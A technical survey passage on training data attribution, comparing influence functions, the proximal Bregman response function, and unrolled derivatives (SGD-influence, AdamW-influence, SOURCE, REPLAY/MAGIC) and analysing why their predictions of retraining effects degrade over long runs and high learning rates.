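Removing the 1 from the half-trained mean under the PBRF without damping changes the mean by −0.106, to −0.056. This is below every number in the data because the PBRF removes the full effect of the 1 from a model that had moved only halfway in response to it. The influence formula predicts a change of −0.095, so its error relative to the PBRF is again 10%. With λ = 2, the PBRF change happens to be −0.05, the same as the effect of leaving the 1 out of the half-finished run. Bae and colleagues point out this similarity between damping and early stopping for quadratic losses.

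### How much of the disagreement came from the straight line

Bae and colleagues measured the gap between cold-start retraining and the computed influence score in five stages. They trained each network on the full dataset, then repeated the experiment 20 times with a different random example deleted each time. Cold-start retraining used the original starting values and batch order, and ran for one and a half times the original number of epochs. The warm-start procedures ran for half the original number. They compared neighbouring procedures by the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

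| Source of disagreement | What differs | Small network, clothing images | ResNet-20, handwritten digits | Two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Starting again or training onward | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Adding the penalty on parameter movement | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Replacing the loss with the prediction penalty | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
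| Linearisation error | Replacing the PBRF with its straight-line estimate | 0.00 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Computing the matrix inverse approximately | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

All five distances rounded to zero for regularised logistic regression. In the neural networks, the first three distances were much larger than the last two. Linearisation error was at most 0.001 everywhere except in the language model, where it was at most a sixth of each of the first three distances.

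The correlations are better evidence of a good estimate than a small distance, which may only mean that deleting one example hardly changed the outputs. Across five networks trained on digits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12 for cold-start retraining, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the PBRF.

Subtracting the effect of extra training removes much of the mismatch, even without a special loss function. Bae and colleagues also continued training each of four small networks twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. Its linear correlation with influence scores was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they continued training only without the example.

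These results do not show that linearisation error is small for large changes to the training data, because the experiments in the table removed a single example from datasets that mostly contained thousands. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the digits, linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. More damping reduced linearisation error but widened the proximity gap, so the estimate more closely matched a procedure that was less like retraining.

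The PBRF also restricts changes that some interventions are meant to cause. Suppose a model learned a skill from one source and now uses it to predict text in thousands of other documents. Retraining without that source could change all those predictions, but the PBRF penalises each change. Grosse and colleagues, who computed influence scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, expect the approach to miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) and global rearrangements of a model's internal representations. They tested their scores against the PBRF but did not test whether the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

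### Training the finished model a little further

Anyone who downloads a model without its training code cannot repeat the original run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution should then measure the model's sensitivity to an example instead of the example's contribution to the original training. Their standard for measuring this is to train the model further with and without the example, take the difference in the measured output, and average over many random batch orders. This resembles the paired runs of Bae and colleagues, but it adds averaging and uses the ordinary training loss instead of a Bregman divergence.

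Existing attribution methods approximate this difference. If the parameters move only a short way, a Taylor expansion predicts where further training will take them. Ignoring curvature gives a score proportional to the product of the example's gradient and the gradient of the measured output. Including curvature gives the damped influence formula and, if the model has not converged, a correction term that existing methods omit. Wei and colleagues call the scores without curvature "first-order methods". "Gradient products" is a less confusing name here, because both kinds of score are first-order in the data weight.

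They tested eight methods on six datasets. A small network predicted concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit risk and income from tabular data; ResNet-9 classified photographs; and the language model BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, with 100 random seeds for each. The BERT experiments alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

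Gradient products were among the most accurate scores at the start of further training, but their accuracy fell as training continued. Influence methods that solved for the inverse Hessian iteratively were steadier and sometimes improved, but never matched the best early accuracy of gradient products. This makes sense if the gradient determines the first few steps while curvature increasingly determines where later steps lead. But when Wei and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for further training, the accuracy of the influence methods also peaked and then declined on the concrete and energy data. Schioppa and colleagues had reported a similar decline in 2023.

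Agreement was much lower for photographs and film reviews than for the tables. For film reviews, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero, with one or two large exceptions. Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy data, and found almost no correlation. They leave open how much further training is appropriate, since too little may have no measurable effect and too much may produce a model that is no longer a useful guide to the original.

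### Effects on an average run

Randomness in training can change which counterfactual is being estimated, and it can also hide a real effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. The effect of removing an example is then the change in that distribution. They consider changes in the average output, in its variance, and in the whole distribution, which they measure by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

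Removing training examples can affect the average prediction and the variation between runs differently. In a small regression problem, removing one point caused the largest change in the average prediction, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. In networks trained on data about concrete and on digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random groups of examples once by their effect on the mean and once by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about what chance would produce.

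Training noise lowers the LDS and can also explain near-zero correlations in leave-one-out tests, where researchers retrain without one example. Removing one example usually changes the average very little, so noise can hide the effect. For a network trained on the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models did not need to share seeds. Bae and colleagues retrained once for each deletion, so noise may account for part of the disagreement they found. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues made their predictions with derivatives taken through each training run, the subject of the next section, and not with the classical formula.

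Mlodozeniec and colleagues do connect the two. They prove that for plain stochastic gradient descent, under certain conditions, the derivative taken through a run approaches the influence formula at whichever local minimum the run reaches. The loss need not be convex, but the proof requires that:

- the gradients and curvature are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and their derivatives stay bounded;
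- the learning rate shrinks towards zero, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite;
- the run approaches a local minimum, not a saddle point, and the smooth path that gradient descent approximates converges fast enough near it;
- the removed example has no gradient along flat directions at the minimum, and the curvature in all other directions stays above some positive level.

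The formula handles flat directions by using a pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which leaves them out. But the derivative may have a component along those directions that depends on the history of the training run. In a small network trained on the concrete data, that component hardly affected the measured outputs, and the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training.

A second proof replaces the training run with a Boltzmann distribution over models, in which models with lower loss are exponentially more likely. As this distribution concentrates on the models with the lowest loss, shifting each model by its influence estimate becomes the best small shift for matching the distribution obtained by slightly reweighting the training data.

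Both proofs concern small changes in the weight given to training data. They show why the formula can be meaningful without a convex loss, but they do not bound the error from deleting a large source. The proof for gradient descent also concerns the limit of long training, which a language model with a fixed compute budget may never approach.

### When a local answer is enough

The two small examples show how much the effect of deletion can depend on the choice of counterfactual. The table gives the effect of deletion on the half-trained mean and on parameter a, assuming starting values that average zero and slight damping for the PBRF.

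| Question | Comparison | Change in the mean | Change in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run | Repeat the run from the same start without the example | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| An average run | Average many runs with and without the example | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| A nearby model | Compare the trained model with the PBRF | −0.11 | 0 |
| A further-trained model | Train onward to the minimum with and without the example | −0.10 | 0 |

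The answers for this run and an average run agree only because these models are so simple. In a neural network, they can differ, since an example may matter in one run and hardly at all in another. The nearby and further-trained models give about twice the original run's effect on the mean and completely miss the effect on *a*.

Bae and colleagues defend the local answer on practical grounds. Someone looking for mislabelled data can use a list of likely errors without knowing exactly how a retrained model would behave. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and ranked every image by how much removing it would affect the model's loss on that same image. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence scores also helped to find them.

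Wei and colleagues ran a similar test of further training after flipping 20% of the labels among the examples they left out. After one epoch, the probability that a flipped example ranked above a correctly labelled one was 0.63 for income, 0.76 for credit risk and 0.995 for film reviews, compared with 0.5 by chance. The local answer was therefore useful for finding flipped labels, though its accuracy varied widely between datasets.

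Finding bad labels is a favourable test, because a mislabelled example often still conflicts with what the model has learned. An example the model has fully learned may have almost no gradient, as the deleted example with a = 1 did. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure in such cases, and that the final model alone does not seem to be enough to determine what an example contributed during training. This makes local scores less useful for crediting data owners or finding which source caused a harmful behaviour.

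Agreement with the PBRF cannot settle those questions either. Wei and colleagues object that Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF's objective to be close to influence functions, so a high correlation mainly shows that the calculation was accurate and the change was small enough for a linear approximation. A developer deciding whether to drop a source from the next training run needs to know how dropping it would affect an average run, and the evidence has to come from retraining with several seeds.

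## Differentiating through every step of a training run

The classical formula uses only the endpoint of training. Unrolling instead follows a small change in one example's weight through every later update until the run stops. This requires the training code and the order of the batches, but it doesn't require an inverse Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. The result describes the actual run rather than a nearby or further-trained model.

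### Dropping an example from one update

Unrolling estimates trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which is the change at the endpoint when a researcher drops one example from one particular update and repeats the rest of the run unchanged. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this name for an idea from *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019). The repeated run has the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order. The dropped example is not replaced, and the update still divides by the original batch size.

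For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the estimate takes three steps to derive. Let θ_t be the parameters before update t, η_t the learning rate, B the batch size and H_t the Hessian of the average loss on that batch. The runs with and without example i reach update t with the same parameters. Leaving out example i removes its share of the update, so the parameters then differ by exactly (η_t/B)∇ℓᵢ(θ_t).

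At the next update, both runs use the same batch but start from slightly different parameters. If the difference is δ, the two batch gradients differ by about Hδ, so the update turns the difference into (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Repeating this until the end of the run and multiplying by the gradient of the measured output gives the SGD-influence formula:

change in f ≈ ∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) · (η_t/B)∇ℓᵢ(θ_t)

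The last factor is the initial parameter change. It contains the example's gradient at the time of the update, so an example that the finished model fits perfectly can still have a large score. The middle factors describe how later updates alter that change. In a direction with curvature σ, each update multiplies it by 1 − ησ. With an ordinary learning rate, the change shrinks quickly in directions of high curvature, persists in flat ones and grows where the curvature is negative. The first factor converts the remaining parameter change into a change in the measured output.

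The model of the mean is a one-dimensional example of this. Suppose it starts at 0 and trains once on nine 0s and one 1, with one number per update and a learning rate of 0.1. If the loss is half the squared distance, the curvature is 1, so each later update multiplies the difference between training with and without the 1 by 0.9. Dropping the 1 lowers the final parameter by 0.1 if it comes last, but by only 0.039 if it comes first, because nine more updates shrink the difference.

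Both predictions are exact, even though the example's weight falls to zero. The classical formula's leverage error does not appear because the example contributes curvature only to its own update, which both runs begin at the same point. In a neural network, the error comes from the later updates, where the gradient is not linear in the parameters. If an example appears in several epochs, Hara and colleagues add one term for each appearance.

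A researcher can compute the formula for all examples at once by working backward, starting with u = ∇φ at the endpoint and replacing u with u − ηHu at each earlier update. The score of each example in a batch is then η/B times the dot product of u with that example's gradient. Hu is the gradient of the dot product of u with the batch gradient, so it can be computed without forming the whole Hessian.

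Differentiating through every step takes a lot of storage. Hara and colleagues saved the parameters at every update, which is impossible for a large model. For larger models, they also considered unrolling only the last epoch. In 2024, the largest known use of exact unrolling was still on a model with 300,000 parameters.

### What changes under AdamW

Language-model developers almost always use AdamW instead of plain SGD. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square:

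m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²  
θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here g is the batch gradient, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages discount older values. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, λ sets how strongly the parameters shrink at each update, and ε prevents division by zero.

With Adam, dropping an example changes the moving averages m and v as well as the parameters. Part of that change stays in the averages and affects updates many steps later, even if the batches at those steps contain nothing similar to the dropped example. The update is also not proportional to the gradient, because its denominator depends on the squared gradient.

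At the first update, the corrected averages equal the gradient g and its square g², so, ignoring ε and the shrinkage term, each parameter moves by exactly the learning rate in the direction opposite to its gradient. Suppose one example supplies half the gradient for some parameter. Dropping it leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged, so the parameter moves just as far, whereas an estimate based on SGD would predict half the movement. The removal affects the parameter in later updates, because both averages carry the smaller gradient forward.

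Deng and colleagues therefore track changes in the parameters, m, and v together. For a model with p parameters, this replaces each factor I − ηH with a 3p × 3p matrix and triples the memory and computation for the backward pass. If β₁ and β₂ are zero and the division by √v̂ is removed, the result reduces to the SGD formula. Their estimate, AdamW-influence, ranked examples more accurately than the SGD formula in all four of their main settings. It still only approximates the derivative, because it replaces each batch Hessian with products of gradients and, in the larger models, uses only random subsets of the parameters.

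### SOURCE as a middle way

Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, introduced SOURCE, a method that needs only a few saved checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each one. The long product of matrices then becomes a geometric series with a short sum. For a segment of K updates with learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g for the example, removing the example from a dataset of n changes the parameters by about

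(1/n)(I − e^{−ηKH})H⁻¹g

In a direction with curvature σ, this formula multiplies the gradient by (1 − e^{−ηKσ})/σ. When σ is large, this factor is close to 1/σ, as in the classical formula. When σ is near zero, the factor is close to ηK, which is as far as K updates can move the parameters. Damping the Hessian with λ = 1/(ηK) gives nearly the same result, so ordinary damped influence scores are roughly what SOURCE gives with a single segment. It also means that λ should be larger for shorter training runs.

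In the half-trained mean example, repeating the run without the 1 lowers the result by 0.050. The undamped influence formula predicts a fall of 0.095. SOURCE comes closer, predicting a fall of 0.049 when it uses one segment and the average of the gradients at the start and end.

SOURCE multiplies the effect of an early segment by e^{−ηKH} for each later segment. A developer can therefore estimate how data from a first stage of training affects a model that was later trained on other data. However, SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, so it cannot distinguish two examples by their positions within a segment.

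Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE by deleting random halves of the training data and retraining at least five times on each remaining half. Using checkpoints from one run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than every competing method on all eight tasks in their main comparison. The advantage was especially large for models that had not converged or had trained in two stages. With six checkpoints, the standard version of SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence scores that use the same approximate Hessian.

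### REPLAY and MAGIC

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) made exact unrolling practical for much larger models. A metagradient is the derivative of the final model's output with respect to any continuous choice made before training, such as learning rates or pixels, computed back through every update of the training run. When the choice is the data weights, the metagradient is the list of influence scores.

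Their algorithm, REPLAY, avoids saving every optimiser state by training again from saved points:

1. Train the model with every random choice fixed, and save the optimiser state at the start of each of k segments.
2. Compute the gradient of the measured output with respect to the final optimiser state.
3. Re-run the last segment from its saved state, dividing it into k smaller segments, and continue dividing until k consecutive states are in memory.
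4. Step backward through these states. At each update, record how the data weights in that batch affect the output through that update, then carry the gradient back to the state before it.
5. Delete these states, rebuild the stretch before them and continue to the start of the run. Add up the recorded effects for each example.

REPLAY runs training 1 + log_k(T) times, where T is the number of updates, and the number of states it saves grows in proportion to k·log_k(T). With 1,000 updates and k = 10, it saves about 30 states instead of 1,000 and does the equivalent of four training runs, not counting the backward steps. Each backward step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass because it differentiates a calculation that already contains a gradient. The 2025 implementation also could not use the low-precision arithmetic that speeds up normal training.

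MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, uses REPLAY to compute the influence scores and adds them up to predict the effect of a deletion. Each measured output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while two established methods took 20 to 100 times as long. The established methods can reuse most of their computation for other outputs, but MAGIC must be rerun for each one.

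REPLAY needs a fixed seed and data order because each re-run must reproduce the original states exactly. With both fixed, any error in a retraining test comes from the prediction rather than from chance. A developer can average the scores from several seeds to predict the effect on an average run, but cannot recover the effect on one particular run from that average.

### Smoothness in the data weights

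An exact derivative is of little use if it changes abruptly when the data weights change slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights produces only a small change in the derivative. If adding ε to an example's weight raises the loss by 0.01, adding 2ε should raise it by about 0.02.

Standard training often fails this requirement. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, the metagradients were often infinite. They developed a smoothness check that uses three training runs, adding the same random disturbance to the training data at size 0 in the first, h in the second and 2h in the third. Training counts as smooth if most of the change in the parameters from the second run to the third is in the same direction as the change from the first to the second.

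For the image classifier ResNet-9, two changes were crucial for smoothness: normalising activations before each nonlinear step instead of after it, and scaling down the final layer's output. Batch size and network width also mattered. The smoothest versions still came close to the best accuracy. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root in Adam's denominator, because the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero.

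The resulting scores describe the modified training procedure and may not apply to the standard one. An experiment on sabotaging training data gives indirect evidence on whether they do. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the images in a training set so that the model would perform badly. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under the smooth procedure for which they had designed the images. Much of this effect carried over to standard training, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

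As a simple workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training for a few hundred updates first and treating the result as the starting point, so that the derivative covers only the data used after it. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found that the starting point can determine whether the method works for language models trained from scratch. Derivatives over a full run overflowed, while those over short stretches from saved checkpoints predicted the results of retraining well.

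### How well exact derivatives predict deletion

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They trained a ResNet-9 on the 50,000 labelled photographs of CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia for four epochs. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, training only a small set of added parameters. In each case they deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and data order, and compared the predicted losses on individual test examples with the actual losses.

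With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for the established methods. For Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while the established methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes almost exactly. Part of its advantage may come from the test, because the retraining runs shared a batch order that the established methods don't use. Two of the three experiments started from a pretrained model, so they didn't test attribution of behaviour to pretraining data.

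The LDS fell as the deleted share of the training data rose towards 20%. Chen and colleagues, who used a different training recipe for ResNet-9, measured an LDS of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. They found no decline for a small language model fine-tuned for only 256 updates, where the LDS was above 0.99 with either 1% or 5% removed.

MAGIC uses the exact derivative, so a better Hessian or a better model of the optimiser could not prevent this decline. The remaining error comes from curvature in the space of data weights, as it does in the convex models.

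The earlier model with parameters a and b is an extreme case. One example has zero loss when a + b = 1 and the other when a = 1. Suppose training starts from 0 and takes 200 steps on half the squared errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the second example has weight w:

| Weight w of the second example | Final value of a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The exact derivative at w = 1 is less than 0.001, so MAGIC would predict that deleting the example has almost no effect, but deletion halves a. Following the actual run gives the right counterfactual here, but the first-order approximation still fails because nearly all the change in a happens when w is close to zero.

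Random deletion rarely exposes this kind of failure. If three documents contain the same fact, a random 1% deletion removes all three about one time in a million, and a random 20% deletion does so less than 1% of the time. Deleting the source that contains them always removes all three, but these tests of MAGIC did not cover that case.

Gunn (2026) makes a similar objection in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* and adds that extra computation cannot reduce the error of a method that assumes effects add up. Gunn proposes also computing higher derivatives. A dataset of n examples has n² second derivatives, too many to store, so the method chooses random directions in the space of data weights. For each direction, it replaces every number in the training computation with a short polynomial. The polynomial's coefficients give the higher derivatives along that direction, and combining the results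 from many directions predicts the effect of any chosen deletion.

Halving the error requires roughly four times as many directions. Gunn's proof also assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition called stability. So far, the only evidence that real training meets this condition comes from a small set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

### Scores for many outputs at once

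A developer would need 500 runs of REPLAY to attribute 500 answers separately. Chen and colleagues reduce this number with sketched metadifferentiation, which uses the fact that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If REPLAY starts from a weighted combination of the gradients of several outputs, it returns the same combination of their influence scores. One run therefore gives exact scores for the average loss over all 500 answers.

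Recovering separate scores for each output is harder. Chen and colleagues run REPLAY on a limited number of combinations of outputs, then combine the results to approximate each output's scores as closely as possible. Finding the closest approximation requires an extra forward pass through training for each combination. Their method, SPELL, chooses combinations intended to work equally well for all outputs. The table gives its average LDS for 500 outputs when they removed 1% of the training data.

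| Runs of REPLAY | ResNet-9, photographs | Small language model, short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact scores) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than random combinations, which reached 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 runs, but a tenfold saving still meant losing more than half the accuracy.

A second method, MAGE, instead minimises the total squared error in the scores. With 100 runs on the photographs, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was lower, at 0.34, because the outputs' scores differ enormously in size. In a larger set of 1,000 test images, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99% of the total squared size, so MAGE can achieve a small total error while predicting most of the other outputs badly. Exact derivatives predicted even the outputs with small scores well, with an LDS of 0.88 for the quarter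 with the smallest. A developer can check for this imbalance before running REPLAY, because in both experiments, ranking the outputs by the size of their gradients at the endpoint gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size of their influence scores.

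## Why predictions fail over long runs and large learning rates

MAGIC's accurate predictions came from short runs or from fine-tuning a pretrained model. When a run has thousands of updates or a large learning rate, even the effect of dropping one example from one batch becomes hard to predict. This initially changes the parameters only slightly, but later training can amplify the change until a linear estimate is no longer accurate.

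### How errors build up between updates

Suppose that dropping an example has changed the parameters by Δ_t by the time of update t. Both runs then train on the same batch. Under plain SGD, the difference between them becomes

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t − η_t[g_t(θ_t + Δ_t) − g_t(θ_t)]

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on that batch. The unrolled estimate replaces the part in brackets with H_tΔ_t. Unless the loss is quadratic, this leaves a remainder, which depends on how quickly the curvature itself changes. If e_t is the gap between the true and the estimated difference, then

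e_{t+1} ≈ (I − η_tH_t)e_t − r_t

Each update adds a new error r_t. It also shrinks, preserves or enlarges the errors left by earlier updates, just as it does the difference between the two runs. The new error grows in proportion to the learning rate and to the square of that difference. Doubling the initial change therefore doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples each new error.

A model with one parameter can show the consequences. Suppose its loss is (θ² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak between them at 0. An early update moves θ to 0.01, but without one particular training example it would have moved θ to −0.01. Training then continues with a learning rate of 0.1 and never uses that example again.

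| Later updates | Predicted effect of dropping the example | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 30 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 50 | −0.67 | −1.56 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The derivative is exact in every row, so the error comes entirely from extrapolating it linearly. Near the peak, negative curvature enlarges the difference between the two runs by about 10% per update, and the prediction stays close to the true effect. By update 50 it is less than half the true effect. By update 100 the two runs are in opposite minima, but the predicted effect is zero because a small enough change at the start would have left θ on the same side of the peak, and so led to the same minimum.

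### How fast two runs drift apart

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved an early general bound on this drift. They change the weight of some training data by ε and keep the starting parameters and batches the same. After a run whose learning rates sum to S,

distance between the endpoints ≤ C·ε·S·(1 + e^{2AS})

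Here C limits how much the change in weight can alter the gradient, and A limits how steeply the loss and its gradient can vary. The sum of the learning rates, S, appears in the exponent, so lengthening the run or raising the learning rate increases the bound exponentially. If 2AS rises from 5 to 10, the exponential rises from about 150 to about 22,000. For a run of fixed length, the bound is still proportional to ε, so a small enough change in weight keeps the two runs close. But the change may have to shrink exponentially as S grows.

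Schioppa and colleagues measured how quickly real runs drift apart, since an upper bound only limits how quickly they can. They took partly trained checkpoints of a BERT model for classifying film reviews and a ResNet for classifying photographs, then continued training with extra weight on 16 examples. In both models, the distance from a run without the extra weight grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, at a faster rate at first and a slower one later.

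They also tested whether influence scores from a checkpoint could predict the results of further training. For each of 32 training examples, they continued training with slightly less weight on that example and recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation between scores and actual changes was high after a few updates but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation for scores based on gradient products peaked at about 0.3 and fell more slowly. BERT's correlation fell more slowly with SGD than with Adam. These scores used only the starting checkpoint, so some of the decline may reflect outdated gradients and curvature. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against scores from a single checkpoint than against derivatives computed over the whole run.

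Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effects of only a limited amount of further training. When they used the scores to correct a model's mistakes, they therefore made at most 50 updates on relabelled influential examples. This worked much better than relabelling random examples for BERT, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, consider the exponential bound too conservative. They give conditions under which an example's influence on the parameters approaches a finite limit as SGD continues. The learning rate must eventually stop rising and stay small relative to the curvature, and the example's gradient must keep shrinking. However, negative curvature enlarges differences in the parameters at any learning rate, and the conditions restrict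 only the curvature's size, not its sign. The guarantee therefore seems to hold only where the loss curves upward. The prediction can also converge to the wrong value. In the example with two minima, the predicted effect converges to 0 and the true effect to −2.

In the same work, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression on digits for 5,000 updates and retrained it without each of 100 examples in turn. The error in the predicted parameters rose roughly in proportion to the size of the removed example's gradient. In language models, they found that tokens with very large gradients could dominate the influence scores even when retraining without them hardly changed the parameters.

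### Learning rate and remaining updates under AdamW

Deng and colleagues separate the errors of unrolled estimates into three classes. Config-level errors arise when the formula assumes the wrong training procedure, such as SGD for a model trained with AdamW. Algorithm-level errors come from mathematical approximations, including the first-order expansion. System-level errors come from rounding and from GPU operations that can give slightly different results each time they run. These errors occur even in retraining, and they turned out to be small.

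To measure accuracy, Deng and colleagues ranked examples by their trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects on held-out loss. They used 200 examples for each of two small digit classifiers, one fully connected and one convolutional, and 50 for each language model. The runs were short, with 78 updates for the digit classifiers, 48 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 64 for Llama 3.2-1B on instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

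| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
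| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for AdamW improved the ranking in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit networks with SGD instead, the SGD formula was more accurate, so the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser used in training.

Predictions failed at high learning rates even with the correct optimiser. For the fully connected network, the correlation was 0.043 at a learning rate of 10⁻² and 0.948 at 10⁻⁶. But the model barely changed in the most predictable run. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update, so 78 updates at 10⁻⁶ move it by about 0.0001 at most.

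The length of the run also mattered more at high learning rates. With GPT-2 on passages of 256 tokens, doubling the number of passages raised the number of updates from 48 to 96. This lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. In the digit networks, Deng and colleagues also ranked the examples within each batch. At all three learning rates, the ranking was nearly perfect for batches near the end of training and less accurate for earlier ones.

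The paper attributes the remaining error mainly to the first-order expansion, but some of it may come from how the formula approximates each Hessian. The formula uses products of gradients, which never have negative curvature, so it cannot reproduce the growth that negative curvature causes.

### Estimating the error and choosing a horizon

A developer cannot rerun training for every example to find out which scores to trust. Deng and colleagues derive a proxy for the error that needs only the original run. At update t, the new error in parameter i is roughly proportional to

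η_t(‖δ_t‖²/√v̂ᵢ + (H_tδ_t)ᵢ²/v̂ᵢ)

where δ_t is the estimated difference between the runs and v̂ᵢ is AdamW's running average of the squared gradient. The part with ‖δ_t‖² comes from changes in curvature, which also cause errors under SGD. The part with H_tδ_t arises because AdamW divides each update by the square root of v̂. Both are largest for parameters whose recent gradients have been small.

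Adding up these terms over the remaining updates gives one number per example and requires one extra product with the Hessian per update. Deng and colleagues compared this number with the true error for all 4,992 training examples, for each digit network at two learning rates, and found rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.89. The proxy could help a developer set aside the least reliable scores, but it ranks errors in the parameters and does not give the size of the error in a measured output. They tested it only on the digit networks.

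Estimating an effect only a few updates ahead reduces the error but misses later effects. Deng and colleagues studied this trade-off with an algorithm that selects data during training. Before each update, it takes a random set of candidate examples and estimates how training on each one now would change the validation loss K updates later. It then trains on the best candidates. With K = 0, it considers only the immediate effect.

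For the fully connected network, the best horizon K of the four tested was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Lower learning rates allow a longer horizon, as the error analysis predicts. The best horizon at 10⁻⁴ may be longer than 25, which was the largest value tested.

Deng and colleagues also compared selecting data during training with selecting it after a completed run and then retraining on the chosen subset. On the two digit networks and two Llama fine-tuning tasks, selection during training with K between 2 and 10 matched or beat selection afterwards. In one Llama task that kept half the candidates, test perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 1.89 with selection during training and 1.96 with selection afterwards. Selection during training also adapts to the current state of the model, so the shorter horizon may not explain the whole improvement.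 Deng and colleagues note that selection after a completed run can still be competitive when training is short or the learning rate is low.

### Attribution over a full run of language-model training

Exact derivatives avoid the substitute Hessian, and Lee and colleagues tested them on language models that learned a skill from scratch. The test was possible because Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) had released the first open-source implementation of MAGIC in *Bergson*. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters and trained on web text mixed with four families of synthetic arithmetic: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and short code traces.

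The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. Lee and colleagues used 200 add-then-multiply problems as a test. The main 152M model solved all of them after about a third of its 91,553 updates, while models trained without arithmetic solved none. The researchers could therefore study the training data behind a new skill without worrying that the model had learned it earlier.

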